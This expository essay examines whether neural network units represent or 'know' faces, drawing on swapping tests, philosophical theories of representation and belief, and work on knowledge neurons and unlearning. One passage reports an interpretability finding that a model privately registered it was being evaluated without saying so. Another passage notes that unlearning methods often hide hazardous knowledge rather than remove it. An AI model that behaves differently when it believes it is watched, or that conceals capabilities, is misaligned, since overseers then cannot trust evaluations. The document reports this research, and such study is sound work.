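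Some swaps should replace a face with an object or the reverse. Others should replace a face with a very different one, such as a drawing or a profile, and leave the answer unchanged. Using activations from images of power sockets, clocks and bodies without visible heads would test whether the unit responds to a feature that other objects share with faces, or to something that often appears with faces. Researchers could also test whether a rival hypothesis, such as "two dark spots on the right", better predicts the answers after the same swaps.

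*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of counting, provides a model for part of this. It swapped activations between the normal and altered pictures in 197 pairs. For 12 of the pairs, it repeated the swap using an activation from an unrelated picture with the same topic and counts. If the activation encodes the count, this replacement should have the same effect as the original one.

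The unit's effect should also exceed the effects of randomly chosen comparable units and of the best unit that the same search finds in networks with random weights. If swapping the unit alone has little effect, researchers should swap it together with other face units before concluding that the network doesn't use it. They could check whether the test works by running it on a network trained to hold a known variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to train one by swapping activations and correcting the weights when the answer is wrong.

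No published study appears to have run this full test on a single face unit. The test can't be run on the 2012 unit because there is no later layer for it to affect. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) comes closer. It copied activations between runs on photographs of people with opposing facial expressions, but it tested whole hidden states rather than a face unit.

Zhao and colleagues found face-selective units in their retrained object classifiers, and researchers could test these units by swapping their activations between pictures. A successful swap would show that the retrained classifier uses the units as a face signal, but the original network would need a separate test on its own task.

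## Representation: use, content and the possibility of error

If a face unit passed the full swapping test, the network would depend on its activation as we would expect it to depend on a signal for faces. Many researchers would then say that the unit represents faces, meaning that its activation stands for the presence of a face. Others would have said so as soon as the unit fired more for faces than for other things, partly because they use the word "represents" differently.

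### Information, usable information and used information

Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists worked together on a review of the term, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*. They sort its meanings into three levels:

1. **Information.** An internal state represents whatever it carries information about. Any function of the input qualifies unless it is constant.
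2. **Usable information.** The information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or be in a format that the system could read. Linear probes usually test for this.
3. **Used information.** The state must actually affect later processing or behaviour.

Suppose a rat is looking for food in a maze, and some of its brain activity carries detailed information about the texture of the walls. At the first level, that activity represents texture. The information doesn't help the rat find its way through the maze, but it would be relevant if the rat could climb out. At the third level, the activity represents texture only if it affects what the rat does.

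Machine-learning researchers commonly use the first sense and call any layer's activations a representation of the input. Baker and colleagues defend this as practical, because it lets researchers ask whether one code is more compact than another, or better at separating identity from viewpoint, without first settling whether either is "really" a representation. The second sense is useful to engineers, because adapting a network to a new task requires readable information, whether or not the original network used it. Zhao and colleagues relied on such information when they retrained the last layer of object classifiers to detect faces.

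Requiring use can also exclude states that matter for learning. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't do much with it yet, but the memory may become useful as they learn the language.

The first sense lets in too much. It implies that a person's heart rate represents their excitement and, because statistical dependence works in both directions, that their excitement also represents their heart rate. Information alone doesn't allow for error either. People who put on prism glasses reach to the wrong side of an object, although their visual system carries as much information about its position as before.

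*Representation with a capital 'R'*, by Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, shows how much the choice of level can matter. They fitted two models that predicted average activity in one person's fusiform face area from the fc6 units of AlexNet. Both predicted the responses to 1,000 new pictures about equally well. For each model, they then switched off the 1% of units with the largest weights and measured which ImageNet categories AlexNet got wrong. The two patterns of errors had a correlation of only 0.149. One set of units mattered for several categories whose photographs contain faces, such as trombones, and the other for categories such as container ships. Predicting brain activity therefore didn't settle which AlexNet units function as a face area.

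*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asks researchers to specify whether they claim that a representation forms or that the network uses it. Many may have the second, stronger claim in mind when they publish evidence for the first. In an informal poll by Baker and colleagues at a 2024 conference, some visitors placed their thinking about representation at a higher level than their published work, and none placed it lower.

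### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines information and use with a third requirement. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

1. **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
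3. **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding treats these as parts of a theory, not as a strict definition, and proposes a test for each. If a probe can predict a property from the network's activations on new inputs, the activations carry information about that property. To test whether the network uses this information, researchers alter the activations to make the property harder to predict while leaving information about other properties nearly unchanged. They then check whether performance falls in the way they would expect if the network had been relying on that property.

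After "the man with the children", a language model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing information about whether the subject is singular should move both towards 50%. If the model instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1% after the removal, it might do worse on the task, but it would still be distinguishing singular from plural.

Harding includes a test for misrepresentation because people appeal to representations to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone suggests that its activations misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. If they do, changing them to indicate a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

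In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) restate the third criterion as something close to a swapping test. Inserting the information that a property is present should make the network more likely to treat the input as if it had that property.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves misrepresentation out. On this account, a state R of a system represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

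1. **Information:** R carries information about the feature.
2. **Exploitability:** the system is able to use that information.
3. **Behaviour:** using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions.
4. **Role:** R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The four conditions are jointly sufficient for a state to be a representation, but Yetman doesn't claim that they are necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still be a representation.

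Yetman argues against the third criterion with a map of Toronto. A driver who consistently reads an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can get by with a map that is accurate only about them. A system's success therefore depends on how it uses a representation as well as on whether the representation is accurate. Another objection is that knowledge can't be false, even though it is a kind of representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out conditions for beliefs, also calls the criterion redundant for its purposes.

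The map examples are a good reason not to blame every failure on misrepresentation. But they don't count against a criterion that requires only that error be possible, because a map can be wrong about a street however the driver holds it. Similarly, someone who knows that a shop is open is in a state that would have been mistaken if the shop had closed.

The two accounts can still disagree about a particular unit. Suppose a network has to say whether a picture shows a face, and its face unit fires for every face and nothing else. A later unit answers "no" when the face unit fires and "yes" when it doesn't, so every answer is wrong. Switching the face unit off makes the network answer "yes" to everything, which is correct for all the faces. Because this improves performance, the unit fails Harding's test for use. Yetman's account could still count it as a representation, because the network's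 behaviour depends robustly on faces even though its answers are always wrong.

Harding and Yetman also differ on how general a representation must be. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city, and so prefers to consider all behaviour related to a feature. Under Harding's criteria, a unit that helps a network compare two pictures could represent faces for that task. Under Yetman's account, the case for saying that it represents faces would be stronger if it also helped with other tasks involving faces.

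### Face detectors and firing pins

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) complains that "representation" increasingly means little more than an inner state with some causal relevance. He compares the idea of representation to the solid celestial spheres that held the stars in place in Ptolemy's astronomy. Copernicus kept the spheres even though the stars no longer had to move.

Ramsey's best-known argument concerns what he calls the receptor notion, according to which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. As Akagi summarises the argument in *Representation Re-construed*, Ramsey thinks this notion is the justification for saying that certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges and certain cells in a frog represent flies. But pulling a gun's trigger also regularly and reliably moves the firing pin. By the same standard, the pin represents the state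 of the trigger, which Ramsey considers absurd. The pin is a causal relay, and it can pass on an effect without standing for anything.

One way to narrow the notion is to require that something set the state up to respond as it does. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes a receptor as something "set up to be set off by a stimulus". This requirement rules out another of Ramsey's examples, rusting iron that "represents" water and oxygen, because nothing set the iron up to rust. It doesn't rule out the firing pin, which a gunsmith designed to respond to the trigger.

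In *Representation Re-construed*, Akagi agrees that the firing pin doesn't represent anything, but questions whether the receptor notion fairly describes what cognitive scientists do. Researchers who suppress face cells and then test a monkey's perception are investigating more than whether faces reliably make those cells fire.

Other philosophers answer Ramsey by looking at how a system uses the signal. In Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, as Harding summarises it, a state represents something when the information it carries helps to explain how the system performs a function that learning or selection has stabilised. Rosa Cao, in a 2022 paper that Yetman quotes, adds that changing a representation should change behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". In *What are representations for?*, slides for a talk the same year, Cao (2022) separates this functional notion from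 three others, including patterns of activity that merely vary with something of interest.

The firing pin seems to satisfy all three of Harding's criteria, although she wrote them for neural networks. It carries information about the trigger, and jamming it stops the gun from working. If the pin slips forward when someone drops the gun, the gun fires as if someone had pulled the trigger, and holding the pin back would prevent the mistake. Anyone who thinks a face unit represents something and a firing pin doesn't therefore has to point to some other difference between them.

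The most promising difference is how much the supposed content helps to explain. The mechanics of the pin already explain why the gun fires, and saying that the pin stands for the trigger predicts nothing new. The previous section's unit R, which indicates a face on the right, is different if it responds alike to photographs, profiles and drawings. Because these share few pixels, "there is a face on the right" predicts the network's response to a new picture far better than a list of earlier pictures would. Yetman borrows a similar example from Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder in many different ways. The squirrel's goal and sense of space explain all of them, while an account of its nerves and muscles would differ each time.

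R's effect depends on other signals, since the network answers "yes" only if the left-hand picture shows a face too. This does not distinguish R from the pin, because a gun with a safety catch also needs two conditions before it fires. The difference between them is therefore one of degree, and depends on how varied the inputs with the same effect are and how many kinds of later processing use the result. Ward (2026) proposes the stricter rule that a state directing behaviour counts as a representation only if it can be separated from any particular behaviour. By a similar rule, a face unit would be a poor candidate if it led only to the answer "yes" and a better one if it also helped to locate bodies and recall names.

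Ramsey accepts representations that share the structure of what they represent, as maps do, but shared structure alone is easy to find. In the earlier example of eigenfaces, faces A and B are 20 units apart as pictures, and their pairs of coefficients, (20, 10) and (20, −10), are also 20 units apart. The coefficients preserve the distance between those faces whether or not anything uses them. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2026) argues that structural representation can be understood in several ways, and that on each it is unclear whether the notion can avoid making representation trivial.

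### Wrong about sockets, or right about "face or socket"

Suppose a unit fires for every face, for some electrical sockets and for nothing else. It could represent faces, in which case its response to the sockets is an error, or it could represent "face or socket", in which case that response is correct. Philosophers call the problem of determining which one it represents the disjunction problem.

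Measuring information doesn't explain how a unit can make a mistake. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pictures show faces and another 20 show sockets, and that a unit fires on all 120 of these and no others. Its firing carries 0.39 bits of information about whether a picture shows a face, and 0.53 bits about whether it shows either a face or one of those sockets. If a unit represented whatever it carried the most information about, including its mistakes in what it represents would always increase the information, so no unit could make a mistake.

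Fred Dretske, who based a theory of content on information in 1981, faced the same difficulty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for Dretske, a state can't carry the information that a face is present unless one is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he also appealed to function. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so it is wrong if it sticks at "full" as the tank empties. A unit could get such a function from learning. If training shaped the unit because it indicated faces, then that is its function, and it is wrong when it fires on a socket.

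This answer depends on what training shaped the unit to do. In a network trained on labelled faces, firing for a socket would have raised the loss whenever it led to the answer "face", so training would have penalised that response. The 2012 network was trained without labels. If some of its training frames contained sockets, and the filters beneath the face unit helped to rebuild the dark holes, doing so lowered the loss just as rebuilding eyes did. Its training gives little reason to call the response to a socket an error.

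Even labels may not settle what a detector represents. If every face in the training pictures had two dark spots and nothing else did, training favoured a detector of such spots as much as a detector of faces.

Ruth Millikan starts instead with the parts of a system that use a signal, which philosophers call its consumers. On her view, the signal represents the condition that had to hold for its consumers to succeed on the past occasions that explain why the signal exists. For example, cells in a frog's brain respond to small, dark, moving things and make the frog snap. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors when the thing was food, so the cells represent food and misrepresent a moving, inedible pellet. Karen Neander gives more weight to what produces the signal. On her view, the cells represent something small, dark and moving, so they represent the pellet correctly. Baker and colleagues note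 that researchers still debate the case, decades after discovering what the cells respond to and what they do.

Millikan's theory gives the 2012 face unit no clear content, because the unit had no consumer (a part of the system that used its output), even during training. The network's decoder worked from the filter units, and the face unit's own activation entered the training formula at most through the sparsity penalty.

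Another answer is based on how later computation currently uses the signal. Two hypothetical networks each output "person", "socket" or "neither". Both have the same face unit, which fires for faces and for a particular socket, and a plate unit, which fires for flat plates on walls. Network A outputs "person" whenever the face unit fires, and "socket" if only the plate unit fires. Network B outputs "person" if only the face unit fires, and "socket" if both units fire. Both networks output "neither" in all other cases.

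| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for a face | Person | Person |
| Answer for the socket | Person (wrong) | Socket |
| Answer for the socket with the face unit switched off | Socket | Neither (wrong) |

Network A treats the socket as a face, and silencing the unit corrects the mistake, so by Harding's test the unit misrepresents the socket. Network B uses the same activation as a sign of some feature that faces and sockets share, and silencing the unit creates a mistake. The unit fires for the same pictures in both networks, and silencing it has the same effect on their answers for faces, so the two networks can be told apart only by silencing the unit when the socket is shown.

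How later layers use a detector's output doesn't always settle what the detector represents either. If a network only has to tell people from chairs, its later layers may treat "face" and "face or socket" the same way, so their behaviour wouldn't show which of the two the detector represents.

### Errors about illusory faces

Illusory faces are a real case of the socket problem. Zhao and colleagues' retrained object classifiers classified some illusory faces as real ones. The last layer was trained to separate faces from objects, so by its learning history these answers are mistakes, but the units that feed it were trained only to classify objects. A unit that responds to dark round parts may have helped to recognise belts, in which case its response to the holes in a belt that looks like a face would be correct. Harding raises a similar complication for language models, which go through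 several stages of training with different objectives.

The recordings from macaques also allow more than one answer. The sites Sharma and colleagues recorded from still showed some preference for scrambled illusory faces. On a view like Neander's, the sites could represent certain parts and be right whenever those parts are present. On a historical view like Millikan's, what they represent would depend on what the responses were useful for. Macaques that grew up without seeing faces didn't develop normal face patches, which suggests that these regions exist partly because of experience with faces. That makes it more plausible to call a response to a belt an error, though it doesn't establish what any single cell represents.

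Baker and colleagues add that whether there is an error can depend on what reads the signal. Real and illusory faces might produce different patterns of activity that a complex decoder could separate and a linear one could not. If later brain areas can read only what the linear decoder can, they will treat some objects as faces. But if later areas could tell the patterns apart and failed to do so, the error would be in how they use the signal, which Baker and colleagues call misuse. In the case of the prism glasses, too, the information is intact but leads the hand to the wrong place.

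Researchers could test this by suppressing face cells while a monkey looks at an illusory face. If the monkey normally inspected the "eyes" as it would those of a real face, but stopped during suppression, the cells' activity would have contributed to the mistake. If its behaviour didn't change, the cells might be responding to a shape that the rest of the brain had already interpreted correctly, or other cells might be compensating.

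### The standards applied to three cases

The table applies each standard to the 2012 face unit, an eigenface coefficient, and a unit that has passed a swapping test for "face present".

| Standard | 2012 face unit | Eigenface coefficient | Unit that passes a swapping test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information is usable | Yes | Yes, about how faces differ | Yes |
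| System uses the information | No | Only to rebuild pictures | Yes |
| Information, use and possible error | No | Yes, for brightness | Yes |
| Information, exploitability, behaviour and role | Not met | Doubtful | Yes, if the behaviour is robust |
| More than a causal relay | No | No | Disputed |

All three cases count as representations in the permissive sense. The unit that passes a swapping test also meets the standards that require use, so the choice of definition matters most for the other two.

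Within the network alone, the 2012 unit fails every standard that requires use, because no later layer received its activation. But Le and colleagues classified pictures by putting a threshold on that activation, and if we count the threshold as part of the system, the unit is used to detect faces. When this larger system misclassifies a picture, correcting the unit's activation would correct the answer. The larger system therefore meets Harding's criteria for face detection, although its user is a group of researchers and not another part of the network.

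Baker and colleagues point out that an outside user can change what a state represents. For example, a login system could use recordings of someone's brain activity to identify them, whatever that activity represented in their brain. Similarly, the 2012 unit may represent faces only for people who use it to find faces.

The eigenface coefficient is a representation by Harding's criteria if the task is to rebuild a picture. In the earlier example, setting the first coefficient to zero for the new face raises the squared error from 4 to 328. A wrong value would make the reconstruction too bright or too dark, and correcting the value would fix the brightness. So the coefficient represents how bright the face is overall. It doesn't represent that a face is present. It was 20 or −20 for the four original faces and 10 for the grey wall, and no single threshold separates 10 from both 20 and −20.

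Yetman's condition on behaviour is harder for the coefficient to meet, because eigenfaces fail when a face shifts by a few pixels. Compressing pictures does not in itself rule out representation. Yetman answers the claim that language models are only compression algorithms by saying that compression may be how they form representations.

Even if the unit passes a swapping test, Ramsey's objection remains, because R could still be an elaborate relay. If some other feature appears with faces in every test picture, it also remains open whether the unit represents faces or that feature. Harding allows that when researchers can't separate two properties, it may be genuinely indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

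## From a face signal to knowledge of faces

Suppose a network passes the full swapping test, so that later layers use one of its units as a signal for "face present". The last premise of the 2012 argument, that such a network knows what a face is, still needs support. Many cameras contain a chip that produces a face signal, which the camera uses to focus the lens and which is sometimes wrong. Yet most people would hesitate to say that the camera knows what a face is.

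### Sorting faces, having the concept and knowing facts

People who say a network "knows" faces can mean at least three things. One is that it can tell faces from everything else. This ability comes in degrees, which recall and specificity measure.

Knowledge of faces can also mean having the concept of a face, which involves combining it with other concepts and drawing inferences from it. Someone who has the concept understands "a face without a mouth" even if they have never seen one. If they see a face at a window, they infer that somebody is in the building and may be able to see them.

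The third is knowing facts about faces, for example that they change with age. People can learn such facts from a book.

The camera's chip has only the first kind of knowledge. It detects a face but doesn't infer that there is a body or a person. But the boundary isn't sharp. A camera that takes the picture only when everyone's eyes are open combines "face" with "eyes open", which is a small step towards using a concept.

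People with prosopagnosia have trouble recognising individuals by their faces, sometimes even close relatives. They can usually see that something is a face, and they understand what faces are as well as anyone. People blind from birth can't sort pictures of faces, but they also know what faces are.

| | Tells faces from other things | Tells people apart by their faces | Has the concept of a face | Knows facts about faces |
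|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's face-detection chip | Yes | No | No | No |
| Person with prosopagnosia | Usually | Poorly or not at all | Yes | Yes |
| Person blind from birth | Not by sight | Not by sight | Yes | Yes |

Sorting pictures is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having the concept of a face. Le and colleagues wrote that their unit had learned "the concept of faces", but their experiments measured only how well it sorted pictures.

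### Four tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, developed tests for the second sense of "know". They started from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that concepts apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts and thoughts, and act as causes and effects in the mind. Fodor also required that people be able to learn and share concepts.

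Lovering and Pavlick tested five image models on pictures of simple shapes. Three of the models had been pretrained on other pictures. The shape pictures fell into 18 classes with made-up names, one for each combination of three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of edge. A "dax", for instance, consists of ovals in a horizontal layout with clean edges. The researchers trained one linear probe to predict the class from a model's activations, and others to predict simpler concepts such as "oval".

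| Test | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The name changes when the shape, layout or edge changes, and not when the position or size does | About 98% correct |
| Same type | A probe for "vertical" also works on classes it wasn't trained on | Well above chance |
| Modularity | After removing layout, probes can no longer read layout but can still read shape and edge | Mostly passed |
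| Causality | After removing layout, the naming probe confuses classes that differ only in layout | All five models failed |

The grounding result depended on the training pictures. When Lovering and Pavlick gave each class its own colour in 99% of the training pictures, the pretrained models named only about 75% of new pictures correctly when colour no longer matched the class. Guessing would get 5.6% right. They argue that such errors don't show that a model lacks the concepts, because a system with explicit symbols could also learn a misleading association.

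The causality test failed because the naming probe could still distinguish the layouts after the removal. This can happen if, for example, two numbers in the activations are both 1 for ovals and −1 for rectangles, and the "oval" probe uses only the first while the naming probe uses only the second. Setting the first number to zero then disables the "oval" probe but doesn't affect the naming probe.

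Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a model might store "ovals in a horizontal layout" as a separate concept from "oval" and "horizontal". If so, the class name the model gives could depend on the combined concept alone. They looked for signs that earlier layers build the combined concept from its parts. If they do, probes should identify a class only in layers where they can also identify its parts, and this was the case. Errors should also match, so that if a layer's activations made an oval look like a rectangle, the model would make the same mistake in the class name. In most models, the errors didn't match until the final layer.

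The removal method may also explain the failure. In the main test, Lovering and Pavlick removed only the most prominent direction for each concept, which could leave a second copy of the concept intact. Removing more directions damaged the concepts they wanted to keep. They therefore leave open whether the models or the method failed.

Even passing all four tests would be a modest result. Lovering and Pavlick describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient. The tests don't cover inference, and they combine concepts only with "and", as in "oval and horizontal", while "a face without a mouth" also needs "without". Lovering and Pavlick also point out that someone can mistake a cat for a skunk and still have the concept of a cat, so poor sorting doesn't count against having a concept. When they gave 150 people the same naming task, the most common answer matched the correct name only 63% of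 the time.

### When an internal state resembles a belief

Knowing that a particular picture shows a face is different from knowing what faces are. Philosophers usually say the first requires at least a true belief that isn't true merely by luck. Suppose the 2012 unit had responded to the way one photo collection framed its pictures. It would have classified most of the test pictures correctly, but only because all the faces happened to come from that collection.

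In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief. They look for a state that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. The more fully a state meets the conditions, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

**Accuracy** requires the state to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because other properties can coincide with truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that coincided with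 truth in the original sentences.

Coherence requires a model to give compatible answers to related sentences. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence alone doesn't show that the answers track truth, since answers that track what most Westerners believe could be equally coherent.

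**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because a code that differed for every subject would be of little use to researchers. They cite some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

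**Use** requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers change its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it might recommend a newspaper instead. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief's effect depends on what else the model is trying to do. For example, true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would write different things.

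These conditions suggest further tests for a face network. If it places a face on the left of a picture, it should place that face on the right when the picture is mirrored. It should use the same internal code for faces in photographs and drawings, and when that code changes, the network's other conclusions should change too.

Researchers already attribute beliefs to language models based partly on their activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and reported cases where "Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated", a finding they supported with other methods. By Herrmann and Levinstein's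 standards, a description that mentions an evaluation shows only that the activation contains information about one. To count as a belief, the signal would also have to be accurate across many kinds of conversation and affect what the model does.

### "Knowledge neurons"

The third sense of "know" concerns facts, and researchers have made claims about individual units in this sense. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the units in BERT that express facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". Following earlier work, they counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the missing word correctly.

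For each fact, they used several differently worded prompts and scored every unit by its contribution to the right answer. If $P(v)$ is the probability of that answer when the unit's activation is $v$, and $a$ is its normal activation, then

$$\text{score}=a\int_0^1 P'(\alpha a)\,d\alpha=P(a)-P(0)$$

The score is therefore how much the model's probability would fall if the unit were silent. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. For each fact, they kept the units that scored high on most of its prompts, which left about four of BERT's nearly 37,000 units. For comparison, they also chose units by activation alone.

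| | Units chosen by contribution | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the right answer's probability with the units set to zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change with their activations doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |
| Average activation on web texts that mention both parts of the fact | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on random texts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The units with the highest activations were active on almost every input and hardly affected the answer, which is a good reason not to choose units by how strongly they fire.

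The 29% fall is limited evidence because the score already measures the effect of silencing a unit. Doubling the activations and testing the units on new web texts provide more independent support. The changes are also relative, so a 29% fall would lower the probability of a right answer from 60% to about 43%, which could still make it the model's first choice.

### Knowledge or patterns of words

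In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They had BERT choose between words such as "those" and "that" in sentences like "Carl cures those horses". They found one unit for singular words and another for plural words.

Silencing the plural unit made "these" and "those" less likely, along with other plural words, such as "several", that were not used in the search. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which more often goes with plural nouns but can describe a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the unit reflects which words tend to occur together, not a grammatical rule.

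These units didn't control the model's choices either, since silencing them reversed at most 5.2% of its grammar decisions. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests on facts, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases.

They also examined ROME, a method that changes a layer's weights to insert a new fact. Edited models almost always gave the new answer to the original prompt, but the change often didn't carry over to related prompts. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still called Ottawa Canada's capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

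One of their examples is weaker than the others. The edited model still said that Rome was the capital of Italy, and they count this answer as a failure to learn that Rome was now the capital of Canada. But the edit hadn't changed Italy's capital, so the answer was still correct.

Niu and colleagues conclude that these layers store "token expression patterns", which affect what words the model produces but don't amount to knowledge. Their results are good evidence that a handful of units doesn't contain everything the model knows about a fact, but weaker evidence that the whole model lacks knowledge. If an edit changes the answer to one question but not to its paraphrase, the edit may have left unchanged other parts of the network that also store the fact. Before the edit, the model gave compatible answers about Ottawa in both directions. Niu and colleagues recommend studying complete circuits,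 including attention.

Later work addresses several of these problems. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) looks for units that contribute to the same fact in several languages. It would be harder to argue that such units merely reflect particular words, although names like "Ottawa" look much the same in many languages. The paper also argues against using zero activation as the baseline for measuring contributions, since a unit at zero can still carry information.

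*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that separates a model's weights into components, finds the ones that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, edits them and reassembles the weights. The method targets these components instead of whole units that store a fact.

The most recent evidence supports part of each side's case. Shone and Dunlap found that a fact usually depends on many units, which helps explain why silencing a few seldom changes an answer. But most of those units represent related concepts, so the network's contribution to the answer is more than an unreadable mixture of word statistics.

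### Knowledge that behaviour no longer shows

A network can also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to try to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide this knowledge rather than remove it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) likewise describes a gap between a model that seems to have forgotten information and one that no longer contains it.

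Removing a specific ability from a model seems possible if developers plan for it during training. Anthropic trained a model so that each of several specialised subjects had its own module. Deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as never training on the subject, without lowering general performance.

Hidden knowledge makes it harder to say what a network knows. Suppose a simple face classifier gives the answer with the highest score, and someone subtracts 1,000 from the score for "face". The classifier will never answer "face" again, but every unit that helped it to recognise faces still works. It has lost the ability to sort faces if we judge it by its answers, but it has lost almost nothing if we judge it by what it could do with that one change reversed.

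People usually say that someone keeping a secret still knows it, and that someone who can't recall a name until they hear its first letter still knows the name. The same is arguably true of the classifier, because the missing step is small and the rest of the organisation is intact. The case is much weaker for information that the network never used, such as the verb tense that Ravichander and colleagues could read from networks whose task didn't require it. An outside observer would have to supply the whole use of that information, rather than one missing step.

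A definition of knowledge based on use must specify the conditions of use. If only ordinary answers count, a network whose answers successfully conceal its knowledge would be classed as lacking it. But if the definition allows any possible change to the network, almost every network knows almost everything, because enough retraining could teach it.

### The case that organised use is enough

On one view, knowing what a face is means having the right abilities, organised in the right way. People judge that a child knows what a face is because she points to faces, draws them, expects to find a body below them and corrects herself when a "face" turns out to be a clock. They don't need to inspect her brain. If a network could do the equivalent, and experiments showed that the same internal signal supported all these abilities, someone who still denied that it knew what a face was would have to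 say what was missing. It would be strange to require something that made no difference to what the network could do, since nobody requires that of children.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system's goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal, so a network trained for something other than knowledge may still acquire it. They are responding to Murray Shanahan's argument that a basic language model has no real knowledge because underneath it only predicts what comes next in a sequence. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and people came to track the truth about many things because it helped them reproduce. The same argument applies to a network trained to compress pictures.

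A harder objection is that good behaviour could come from a giant table that lists an answer for every possible input. Such a table would pass any test of behaviour, but few people would say it understood anything. The view therefore requires organised use, not just correct answers. A network with a reusable face signal can apply it to a new case, while a table needs a separate entry for each one. Real systems also couldn't rely on a complete table, because even 10 by 10 pixel pictures in pure black and white come in about 10³⁰ varieties.

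### The case that no internal signal is enough

The first part of the opposing view is that a single belief or concept can't exist alone. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, the philosopher Donald Davidson held that "beliefs" which don't fit into a largely coherent system aren't beliefs at all. If someone says "that's a face" but has no idea that faces belong to living things, have a front or can turn away, they don't seem to mean what other people mean by "face". A unit could pass every swapping test on whether two pictures both contain a face even if the network knew none of these things about faces.

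Second, the signal must have some connection to actual faces. Suppose we copy a face network into a factory machine whose sensors happen to produce the same numbers that photographs of faces once did. Every activation is the same, and later layers use it in the same way, but the machine has never had any contact with a face, and its signal tracks some condition in the factory. Nothing inside the two networks distinguishes them. If only one of them has a signal about faces, then what the signal is about must depend partly on something outside the network.

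The first part of this view is a greater problem for image classifiers than the second. A classifier trained on photographs is connected to faces through the cameras that took them, but it can do very little with the concept. Language models trained only on text, by contrast, can say a great deal about faces without having seen one. Herrmann and Levinstein mention two replies in defense of language models. One is that a model's words can refer to things through connections outside the model, as a person can talk about Aristotle without having met him. The other is that meaning comes from the roles concepts play in relation to one another, so direct contact with the world isn't necessary.

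Defenders of organised use can accept much of this by counting wide abilities as part of the organisation and responses to real faces as part of the use. The remaining dispute is whether a system with all these abilities could still lack knowledge because of its history or its lack of contact with the world. That question doesn't arise for the 2012 network, because no part of it used the face unit's activation to infer anything.
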